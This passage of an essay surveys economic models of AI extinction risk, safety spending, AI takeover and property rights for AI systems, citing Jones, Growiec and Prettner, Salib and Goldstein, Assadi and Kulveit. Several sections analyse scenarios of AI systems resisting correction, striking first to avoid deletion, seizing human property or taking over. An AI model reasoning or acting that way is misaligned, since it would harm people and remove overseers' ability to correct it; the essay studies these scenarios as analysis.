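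This result depends on how the planner counts people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate also means a larger population, and the planner adds up everybody's welfare. The acceptable extinction risk is even higher with a fixed number of births and no discounting, where doubling the length of life would justify a 50 percent risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the main model, giving the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. If AI did not lengthen lives, giving the future more weight would make the planner more cautious.

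Few people would want a government to follow that advice. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) points out that a society that kept accepting such risks would almost surely die out, since its chance of surviving ten risks of 30 percent each would be under 3 percent. If AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, harsimony calculates that a planner who counts every additional person equally accepts a 52 percent risk. A planner who gives much less weight to additional people as the population grows accepts only 8 percent.

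### Growth without AI, and pauses

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the planner switches off the AI. Houlden assumes that it keeps growing by 2 percent a year, and spreads the risk over time. With 10 percent growth, a 1 percent hazard and nearly logarithmic utility, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. With risk aversion of 2 or 3, the planner doesn't run it at all. The planner is more cautious because the AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and because people who will get richer without it have more to lose.

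Houlden also lets the planner pause before running the AI, assuming that each year of safety research lowers the hazard by 10 or 20 percent. At first he found that pausing was worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and the planner either discounted the future very little or had low risk aversion. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had found the best pause near its starting point instead of the best overall. The corrected code finds additional cases where a pause is worthwhile.

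In one example, AI brings 30 percent growth, the hazard is 1 percent and falls by 10 percent for each year of pause, risk aversion is 2, and the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year. Running the AI immediately and stopping after about two and a half years raises welfare by 1.2 percent compared with never running it. Pausing for 20 years first raises welfare by 2.1 percent. However, the hazard falls during the pause only if somebody does the research, and the calculation assumes that no rival runs the AI in the meantime.

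### Spending on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

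In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in about ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until then, or 29.5 percent if it also cares about one future generation. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was very small or hard to reduce.

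But the 15.8 percent doesn't seem to follow from the baseline. Jones values removing all of the avoidable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs 158 percent of a year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The formula appears to count one year of the cost instead of ten, and the simulations use the same formula. If the cost covers all ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. It becomes positive once the risk is above about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent it is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

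The general case for spending more may still be right. The baseline assumes that the first 1 percent of a year's GDP would remove less than 1 percent of the avoidable risk, which is pessimistic for a field that has received very little money. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put it at over $310 billion a year for the United States. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider cost-benefit analysis a better guide for democracies than arguments about the distant future, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

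Who gains from AI also matters less to the spending estimate than to the stopping rule. Jones bases the value of life on what Americans are willing to pay today to reduce their risk of death, so people would have reason to spend on survival even if AI never made them richer.

### What the representative person hides

In the stopping rule, g is both the economic growth from AI and the consumption growth of the people who might die. These are the same only if people receive all the gains. The following illustration applies Jones's rule to an economy where people don't receive all the gains.

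Suppose again that output grows by 10 percent a year and the hazard is 1 percent, but human consumption grows by only 2 percent because AI systems own much of the capital or absorb much of the output. The benefit-to-risk ratio for people is then 2 instead of 10. Since a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption, the planner should not run the AI at all. Human consumption would have to grow by more than 6 percent a year for the risk to be worth taking.

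A planner who looked at output instead of human consumption would run the AI for 40 years. With logarithmic utility, the results would be:

| After 40 years | People receive all the growth | Human consumption grows by 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 55 times | 55 times |
| Human consumption, if people survive | 55 times | 2.2 times |
| Chance of survival | 67% | 67% |
| Expected utility (6 without AI) | 6.7 | 4.6 |

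In the last column, people accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction to become about twice as rich, and they are much worse off on average than if they had never run the AI. If their consumption would have grown by 2 percent without AI, as Houlden assumes, they gain nothing by taking the risk.

Modeling one representative person also leaves out differences among people. Jones notes that the poor would be more willing than the rich to gamble on faster growth. With risk aversion of 2, a 1 percent hazard and 10 percent growth, someone with half the average consumption would run the AI for 11 years, while someone with twice the average would never start it. Both calculations assume everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the gains went mainly to those who already owned the capital, as Trammell and Patel expect, the poor would have little reason to gamble.

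### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) covers a wider range of outcomes. Growiec and Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, first circulated the paper in January 2025. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it.

They break this probability into four parts:

- p₁ is the probability that AGI arrives.
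- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the world's most important decisions.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that it starts with good goals but resists correction when they turn out to be flawed.

Putting these together gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each is 50 percent, p(doom) is about 19 percent.

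If the AI takes over and its goals stay compatible with people's, the result is "cornucopia", an economy that grows as fast as people and machines can build computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner think growth could reach 20 to 30 percent a year.

They also describe several ways things could go wrong. The AI might not care about people and might use all the energy and materials for something else. It might care about a faulty definition of consumption that leaves out fresh water or oxygen, or that includes an addictive drug. In such cases people might die at once, or only when the AI discovers a technology that lets it stop providing what they need. A well-meaning AI could also miss a danger that builds up as the economy grows, such as pollution. Or the AI could stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

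### How much risk their planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner compare these outcomes with a world where AI does not take over and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In their main example, growth after a takeover is 30 percent and the discount rate is 3 percent. They calculate the largest immediate risk of extinction that a planner would accept. They also calculate how far in the future extinction would have to be for the planner to accept it as a certainty.

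| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They consider risk aversion of 1.5 realistic. The sharp drop between 1 and 1.5 occurs partly because utility has an upper bound only when risk aversion is above 1. At 1.5, if the hazard also rises steadily with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts a takeover.

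These risks are far smaller than Jones's, even though both papers use the same kind of utility function. Most of the difference comes from how Growiec and Prettner scale consumption, which they measure in multiples of a subsistence level at which life is worth no more than death. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. Someone who consumes $47,000 a year would therefore need only $1 a year to subsist, and losing a year of life would far outweigh any gain in consumption.

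The next table repeats the calculation with Jones's value of life.

| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life on their scale, in years of consumption | Acceptable immediate risk on their scale | Acceptable immediate risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

For the middle row, a value of 6 means that people now consume 16 times subsistence, which is much more plausible than 47,000 times and fits what Americans pay to avoid danger. So the conclusion that a planner would accept a takeover only if AI were almost completely safe depends heavily on the scale. The conclusion that bounded utility makes the planner much more cautious holds with either value.

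### Paying to avoid doom

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption people would permanently give up each year to live in cornucopia with no risk. They answer this only for logarithmic utility, because with higher risk aversion the planner either rejects AI or would give up almost all consumption.

| Danger | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
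| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction, then a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 93.9% |
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, then a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years | 25% |

Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption would be almost unbearable at first. But consumption in cornucopia grows by 30 percent a year, so people would return to today's standard of living in about seven years. They would then go on getting richer, staying about seven years behind those who gave up nothing.

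Growiec and Prettner conclude from these figures that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Comparing the figures with current spending is not enough to show this, because they are what people would pay for complete safety, which is not available. How much people should spend on research depends on how far it would reduce the risk. Jones's spending model includes this effect, but Growiec and Prettner's does not.

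### Takeover as the price of growth

Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover. Managing companies, governing countries and commanding armies are work the economy needs. If people keep doing this work, they will hold back the rest of the economy, and companies or countries that leave the decisions to AI will outcompete those that do not.

This leaves out a middle case in which people keep control and the economy still grows faster than before. Growiec and Prettner describe such a scenario, but their calculations always set growth without a takeover at 1.75 percent. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a year of life worth 6, the planner accepts a 16 percent risk of extinction when the alternative is 1.75 percent growth. If the alternative were 10 percent growth with people still in control, the planner would accept only 5 percent. So a planner who believes the economy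 can grow fast under human control should be more cautious about handing over power. Growiec and Prettner would reply that people could not keep control for long because of competition.

After a takeover, the AI decides who gets what, so people can prosper without owning anything. Cornucopia therefore depends entirely on a very strong form of the transfer premise, in which the AI devotes the whole economy to human welfare forever. If the AI let human consumption grow by only 2 percent a year and used the rest of the output for something else, the acceptable risk would fall from 16 percent to less than 1 percent.

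Even an AI devoted to human welfare could leave many people badly off, depending on whose welfare it counted and how. Growiec and Prettner compare three possibilities. An AI that maximised total welfare might create a huge population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might keep the population small, by means ranging from birth control to killing. One that cared only about the worst-off person would take from the rich until everyone had the same. Growiec and Prettner leave inequality out of their numerical results. They also count permanent disempowerment as doom and give the survivors' lives no value in the calculation.

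### The value of a world without people

Both papers give a world without people a value of zero. This follows from the consumer premise, because only human consumption counts towards welfare. But if the AI systems that replaced people had good lives, some philosophers would say their welfare should count too. If those systems suffered, the world might be worse than an empty one.

Suppose the world after extinction is worth k times as much as the world in which people survive with AI. The acceptable risk is then the original figure divided by 1 − k. If k is one half, Jones's 4.9 percent doubles to 9.8 percent. If k is −1, because the AI systems suffer as much as people would have flourished, the acceptable risk falls to about 2.4 percent. Growiec and Prettner call their welfare function "human-centric", so readers at least know that they chose to count only human welfare.

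### Choosing a probability

Jones admits that he made up the extinction risks in his model. Growiec and Prettner do not forecast p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction, but list public estimates of it, from less than 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to more than 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). None of these numbers can be checked against past cases, because no AI takeover has happened.

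The results are very sensitive to the assumed hazard of extinction. With logarithmic utility, Jones's planner runs the AI for 40 years if the hazard is 1 percent a year and never switches it on if the hazard is 2 percent. A planner who thought the two equally likely would run it for about seven and a half years, with an 11 percent chance of extinction. The planner can use the model to work out what follows from a belief about the hazard, but not to justify that belief. Houlden adds that a planner who expected to learn more might do better to wait, since extinction is irreversible.

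A single p(doom) also leaves out information that the planner needs. If each of Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities is 50 percent, p(doom) is only 19 percent, mainly because AGI may not arrive or may not take over. If it does take over, the chance of doom is 75 percent, which is the relevant figure for a planner deciding whether to allow a takeover.

Growiec and Prettner give nine sets of values for the four probabilities, each roughly matching a public estimate of p(doom). They stress that the values are their own illustrations, not the experts' views. With their scale for consumption and risk aversion of 1.5, a planner would reject a takeover in all nine cases, even the one that matches LeCun's estimate. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption and delayed doom comes after 50 years, the planner would accept a takeover in the three cases that match the estimates of LeCun,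 Elon Musk and a group of skilled forecasters. The value of life therefore matters most to people who think the risk is fairly low.

### Who decides

In reality, no one fills the role of the planner in these models. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think they may be unusually willing to take risks. Gilson reports that Jones sees the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each expects its rivals to race ahead whatever it does and thinks it might be safer than they are. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

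Even a company owner with ordinary attitudes to risk could choose very differently from other people. Suppose the owner has logarithmic utility and consumes 100 times the average. Running the AI would raise the owner's consumption by 30 percent a year and other people's by 2 percent, with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. By Jones's rule, the owner would run the AI for about 65 years, accepting a 48 percent chance of extinction over that period. Other people would choose never to run it, but they would face the same risk of extinction if the owner did.

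Even a planner who cared about everyone equally might consider extinction less bad than most people do. In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the first much worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for this view, since a population can replace individuals who die but cannot recover from extinction. A planner who also considered extinction much worse would accept less risk than the tables show.

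The planner can choose whether to run the AI and, in some versions, how long to wait or how much to spend on safety, but cannot choose who owns it. Yet in Korinek's model, people die because they have lost the land. If the extinction hazard depends partly on what people own, or on what AI systems could gain by taking it, changing the rules of ownership might both lower the hazard and raise human consumption.

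## Property rights for AI systems as a protection for people

One possible change to the rules of ownership is to let AI systems own property. Most of the economists discussed so far rely on the enforcement premise without giving AI systems any reason to respect human claims. Two proposals try to supply one. In the first, AI systems gain more by trading with people than by attacking them, so they don't attack. In the second, they leave human property alone because seizing it would make their own property less secure.

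### A game of attack and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with the law as it stands. A company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own. A system that could plan ahead would expect this and have a reason to strike first, which in turn gives people a reason to strike even sooner. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, treat people and AI systems as two players. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. They choose these payoffs for illustration (people's payoff comes first):

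| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000.

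Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't change this, because they already expect people to destroy them. A legal right not to be deleted might change it. If people still made AI systems work for them, but the right left the systems with 1,500 and people with 3,500, the systems would do better by obeying than by attacking. But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give up the 1,000 needed to keep the peace and still have the 3,000 they would get by leaving AI systems alone. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because they would otherwise keep whatever it gives to AI systems.

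Salib and Goldstein therefore propose a different set of rights, which corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

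Without enforcement, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets 0. Neither side trusts the other, so they don't trade and each ends up with 1. If a court penalises cheating, a cheat gets only 2, while an honest trade gives each side 3. A successful surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000, far more than a single trade, but it ends the game, whereas trade can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

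| | AI systems attack | AI systems keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People keep trading | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace and war are now both equilibria. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so for peace to hold, each side has to believe that the other wants it. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while people could still make AI systems work without pay. Giving up that advantage would show that people meant to keep the bargain.

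### How much future trade must be worth

The calculation counts a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only mean that peace required more trades. But discounting also limits the total value of the trades, however many there are. If each trade counts for a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/r, which is more than 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, fairly impatient players, who discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year, would still choose peace. With one trade a year, they would choose peace only if their discount rate was below 0.06 percent a year, so almost any impatience would make a surprise attack more attractive.

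In their game, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 in total whenever it attacks, as if it had to give back everything it had earned from trade. A real attacker would keep those earnings and might take the victim's as well. Only future trade, not past trade, would then be a reason for peace. If both sides knew that human work would become worthless on a certain date, AI systems would have a reason to attack on that date, and people would have a reason to attack before it.

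Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that there is less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Neither example involves a group that would soon have nothing left to sell.

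### When human work is worth little

The main objection to this proposal is that people might have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply with Noah Smith's argument from comparative advantage. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is better than people at every job. It might still hire people to maintain its servers, because computing power used for maintenance couldn't be used to find primes. Like Smith's version, this argument works only while computing power stays scarce. They accept that if energy were scarce instead, the system would do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a capable system would solve the energy shortage, perhaps with nuclear fusion, and that chips would then be the scarce resource again.

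People could also sell land or minerals that AI systems value more than people do. But once people had sold them, trade would no longer give AI systems a reason to keep the peace.

War destroys resources, so two sides can both gain from avoiding it even if they have nothing to trade. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If AI systems instead had a 95 percent chance of winning, they could expect 76 percent from a war and people could expect 4 percent. Both sides would still prefer a peaceful settlement, but people might have to accept one that left them with little more than 4 percent.

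An AI system that could win a war against people with almost no losses would have no reason to settle, and Salib and Goldstein say that rights would make no difference to it. They propose rights for systems of "moderate power", a wide range around human ability. They suggest that people could make sure AI systems would lose a lot in a war, for example with a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems took over. Under the proposal, AI systems would also have these rights only if they accepted duties, such as not buying weapons and not improving their own abilities without human oversight.

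### Assadi's argument

In the future Guive Assadi describes, AI systems do all the work and people live on what they own, so his proposal does not require human work to be worth anything. People can own land and companies, including the companies that make AI, but not the AI systems themselves. The systems can refuse work, earn wages and buy any kind of property. He would give these rights only to systems with lasting goals, which he thinks today's systems lack.

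The argument has five steps:

1. A complex economy works only if owners trust that they will keep what they have. Otherwise they stop working and investing.
2. AI systems that earn wages and save them come to own part of the economy.
3. If a group of AI systems seized human property, every other owner would wonder who was next.
4. Owners would then work and invest less, so even the group that took the property would find less to buy.
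5. AI systems therefore do better by leaving human property alone, even when they could easily take it.

To illustrate this, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the constitution and would win a war. He thinks the biggest reason is that the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere.

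Assadi's main historical case is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state took over industry and seized grain from peasants. On Daniel Filan's podcast, in the episode *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation was not the only cause. More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking property from people who produced things. Peasants plant less when they expect to lose their grain, but people who live on dividends have no work to cut back. Alaska is an imperfect comparison for the same reason, because Alaskans work as well as own property.

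Filan suggested that AI systems could agree to take property only from those who do nothing useful. Assadi replied that each generation of AI systems will probably become obsolete too, so a system that expects to live on its savings one day would not want such a rule. If engineers could keep old systems useful by upgrading them, he asked, why could they not upgrade people too? He added that even systems sure of their own safety might hold back from taking property, because weaker systems that felt threatened could go on strike or demand higher wages.

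### A rule that takes only from people

AI systems might instead agree that AI property is safe and human property isn't, much as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without alarming the neighbours. Assadi replies that there are many ways to divide the world into sides, and most never lead to war. If AI systems develop gradually and work alongside people, the natural alliances might be mixed, such as one company's people and AI systems against another's. He thinks denying AI systems rights would make a division between people and machines more likely, and points out that slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people.

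He also doubts that AI systems could coordinate perfectly. They might hide their true strength from each other or be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Showing each other their code might not solve these problems, because neural networks are hard to interpret. He doesn't think better coordination is enough to make expropriation worthwhile either. Amazon, for example, doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, even though the company is far more sophisticated than he is.

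These are good reasons to doubt that all AI systems would act as one. But the reply about obsolescence works well only against a rule that targets the useless, and is much weaker against a rule that targets people. An AI system could support a rule against people without putting its own retirement at risk, because it cannot become human. Amazon and the ice cream seller are also both subject to courts that Amazon does not control.

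Filan notes that people could spare pigs in the hope that future AI systems would follow their example and spare people, but people don't do this. Assadi answers that pigs don't observe any rule against killing, so people have no bargain with them to keep. Assadi adds that most people have never thought about how AI systems might treat them, whereas AI systems would know that better ones were coming.

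Expropriation might also start by accident. Filan imagines that each AI system has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, and that once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. If 200 such systems acted independently, the chance that at least one would seize property would be 63 percent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AI systems might police each other.

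His argument does not apply to a single AI system that rapidly outgrows everyone else, because such a system would not need anyone's trust. Assadi puts the chance of an explosion in AI abilities driven by software alone at 5 to 10 percent. In the interview, he guessed that the risk of outcomes like human extinction or slavery would be about 5 to 10 percent if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't.

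### Wealthy groups without power

Several groups in history have had wealth but too little power to protect it. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants of Jewish descent and used it to find more victims. Merchants from other countries became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. Owners became less trusting, as one would expect from Assadi's argument, but this did not stop the Inquisition, because it kept the property while much of the cost fell on others.

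The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming at its urging, but President Andrew Jackson's government removed them from their land. Assadi considers this a mistake even from the American point of view, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and so worsened a series of costly wars. If he is right and AI systems can make similar mistakes, people could lose their property even when taking it is against the AI systems' interests. Assadi also told Filan that President Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan, which would have taken most of the tribes' land in partly forced sales, was probably economically rational. So even on his account, self-interest does not rule out taking much of what a weaker group owns.

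However, conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. But Assadi told Filan that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run, and that the Mongols gave up a plan to kill the Chinese when an adviser proposed taxing them instead. In both cases the conquered were useful to their conquerors, and people who lived entirely on their assets might not be useful to AI systems.

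The closest case to what people fear from AI is Tasmania, where British settlers killed most of the native population in the nineteenth century and the survivors died out in a penal colony. Assadi stresses that the technological gap between the two groups was enormous and that they shared no legal system. The gap between people and AI systems may become just as large. He hopes that by then AI systems will have spent decades earning and saving under human law, which is one reason he wants them to have property rights while they still depend on people.

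### Ruin by lawful means

Governments can also take property legally, through taxes. Salib and Goldstein consider this danger for AI systems, whose rights would mean little if human governments taxed away their earnings. They reply that few governments tax foreign companies and immigrants into ruin, even though these groups often cannot vote either, because a country that did so would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

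People would face the same danger if AI systems controlled the government, and this reply is weaker in their case. A ruinous tax on wages or new investment is self-defeating because it reduces output, but a land tax does not reduce output. If people had stopped working and lived mainly on rent from land, a government run for AI systems could tax away most of that income with little harm to the economy.

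Suppose a family grows food worth 10 a year on land that an AI system would rent for 50. A tax of 30 percent of the rental value comes to 15, more than the whole harvest. The family has to stop farming and rent out the land, but it keeps 35 of the rent and may be able to buy food elsewhere. With a 95 percent tax, it keeps only 2.5. A tax on energy could do similar damage. Even if AI systems paid most of it because they used the most energy, some people could become unable to afford heating or food.

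Assadi's argument offers limited protection here. Taxes are an accepted part of property law, so AI systems that owned little land would have no reason to see a land tax as a threat to their assets. Systems that owned a lot of land would oppose the tax for their own sake, which would help people too. People could also protect themselves by denying AI systems the vote, as long as the systems obeyed the governments people elected. Salib and Goldstein don't take a firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights.

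### New kinds of capital

The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects people to lose most of their economic power even if nobody taxes or seizes their property. He compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital of their day, which was land. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, even in countries where the change was peaceful, because most of the growth went to new kinds of capital such as factories and railways. Similarly, the most valuable assets in an AI economy may be things that people don't yet own or even recognise.

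People who tried to invest in everything, as index funds do today, could still miss some of the gains. Trammell and Patel noted that some of the fastest-growing companies are closed to small investors, and Millidge adds that some need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the gains. If AI systems are the founders, they will build up capital of their own.

If 1 percent of the value goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners hold half after 69 rounds and less than 1 percent after 459. Millidge thinks that incumbents today probably keep less than half of new value, and at that rate their share would fall below 1 percent in seven rounds. Faster growth makes each round shorter. He adds that people may lose control before they lose ownership, because the managers would be AI systems, and managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do.

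Millidge's remedy is almost the opposite of Assadi's. He would prevent the emergence of independent AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. Assadi told Filan that AI systems will end up owning most property more or less whatever people do, unless nobody builds them. If so, denying them property rights protects the human share only for a while and makes them more hostile. But if independent systems are avoidable, as Millidge believes, granting those rights would give away most of the economy to prevent a conflict that need not arise.

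### A smaller share of a larger economy

Letting AI systems own property abandons both the ownership premise and the first exception in Korinek's survival proposition, which he describes as AI systems having no property rights. The human share of income can then shrink even if everyone honours every human claim.

How fast the human share shrinks depends partly on what AI systems can earn. If anyone may copy them freely, they will earn only their upkeep, as in Korinek's model, and have little left to save. People would keep more of the income, but AI systems without savings would have less reason to defend property, which would weaken the protection Assadi describes. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce. Limiting their numbers might raise their wages and give them more to lose, but also reduce the human share. As a compromise, Assadi suggested to Filan that AI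 developers could own a stake in what their systems earn.

A shrinking share can still mean a rising income. If the economy grows at a rate g and the human share falls at a rate d each year, human income rises as long as

(1 + g) × (1 − d) > 1

If the economy grows by 20 percent a year and the human share falls by 10 percent a year, human income grows by 8 percent a year. If growth slows to 5 percent while the share keeps falling by 10 percent a year, human income halves in about 12 years.

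People also have to be able to buy what they need. In the next example, a fixed population has an income of 100 and spends 20 of it on essentials. A quarter of that 20 goes to goods that depend on land, such as food and housing. The last column shows what the essentials cost if the price of these land-dependent goods rises as fast as the economy grows.

| Year | Size of the economy | Human share | Human income | Essentials at today's prices | Essentials if land-based prices rise |
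|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 6 | 35% | 216 | 20 | 46 |
| 20 | 38 | 12% | 466 | 20 | 207 |
| 30 | 237 | 4% | 1,006 | 20 | 1,202 |

If prices stay the same, people are ten times richer after 30 years but receive only 4 percent of total income. Millidge considers this outcome likely for at least some time, with people living far better than today while their share approaches zero. If the prices of goods that depend on land rise with the economy, people can no longer afford the essentials by year 29, even though their income has grown every year and nobody has taken anything from them.

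People can therefore consume more even as their share of the economy shrinks, if the economy grows fast enough and their income grows faster than both the population and the cost of what they need. They could keep up with that cost more easily if they owned the land and energy sources that supply their essentials, since the rents they collected would rise with prices. But as these assets became more valuable, AI systems would have more to gain by taxing or seizing them.

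## Kulveit's critique: AI consumers, changeable preferences and unstated premises

Salib, Goldstein and Assadi don't assume that AI systems would respect human property, so they look for reasons why they would. Jan Kulveit argues that most economists do assume it, and that this is one of several hidden assumptions that make much of their work on AGI irrelevant or misleading. In his 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he complains that economists let a few numbers change but keep the basic structure of the economy the same.

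To build a model, an economist reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks deciding what to keep is hard and solving the equations is fairly easy. "The math is usually right," he writes, but an economist with different intuitions could have chosen other equations and proved something else. For example, Restrepo's proof of a wage floor is correct, but so is the calculation in which wages fall by 90 percent once production also needs land.

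### Spending by AI systems

Economists treat profit as a means to an end, because the owners and workers of a firm eventually spend what they earn on themselves. Kulveit argues that if AI systems own capital and have their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption too. National accounts aren't designed for this. If a self-owned AI system bought servers and electricity to search for prime numbers, statisticians would probably record the servers as investment and the electricity as a business cost, even though the servers would never lead to more goods for people, as investment normally does.

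Output can therefore rise while no person consumes more. Whether that is bad depends on who counts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has a formula for welfare at each date:

welfare = U(C) + λV(X)

C is human consumption, X is the resources absorbed by AI activity that doesn't serve human intentions, and U and V turn these into welfare. The weight λ runs from 0, the "parasite" view that such activity is pure waste, to 1, the "successor" view that it is the legitimate consumption of humanity's descendants. In this invented example, each unit of C or X simply counts as one unit of welfare before weighting:

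| | Before AGI | People keep their consumption | People lose half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Human consumption | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Absorbed by AI systems | 0 | 600 | 700 |
| Investment | 20 | 320 | 260 |
| Welfare if λ = 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Welfare if λ = 1 | 80 | 680 | 740 |

Output is ten times as high in both of the last two columns, but people are no better off in one and much worse off in the other. Anyone who sets λ above 0.4 would still prefer the last column. The choice of λ is a moral judgement that production data cannot settle.

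Even whether an economy counts as efficient depends on this judgement. Perrier distinguishes AI systems that are tools, or that act for somebody else, from those whose own welfare counts. Suppose a household could use the electricity that runs the search for primes. If the AI system is a tool, giving the household the electricity helps the household and hurts nobody, so the original arrangement was inefficient. If the system's welfare counts, the change hurts the system, so the original arrangement may have been efficient.

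GDP can also mislead when people are the only consumers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that the same technology could bring shorter working hours and better health, or concentrated ownership and the loss of meaningful work. The production function could look much the same in both cases.

### Why economies have served people

Kulveit and five co-authors had made a fuller economic argument a year earlier in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It begins with the figures that consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP and pay for labour is about 60 percent. Kulveit and his co-authors think the economy gives people what they want largely because people do most of the buying and much of the producing. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas wanted to earn money, and because the customer earns money by working too.

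People also influence the economy by going on strike and by avoiding industries they consider harmful. If a company has to pay 20 percent extra to find people willing to do something shameful, the extra pay acts like a tax on that activity. AI workers might do the same work without the extra pay.

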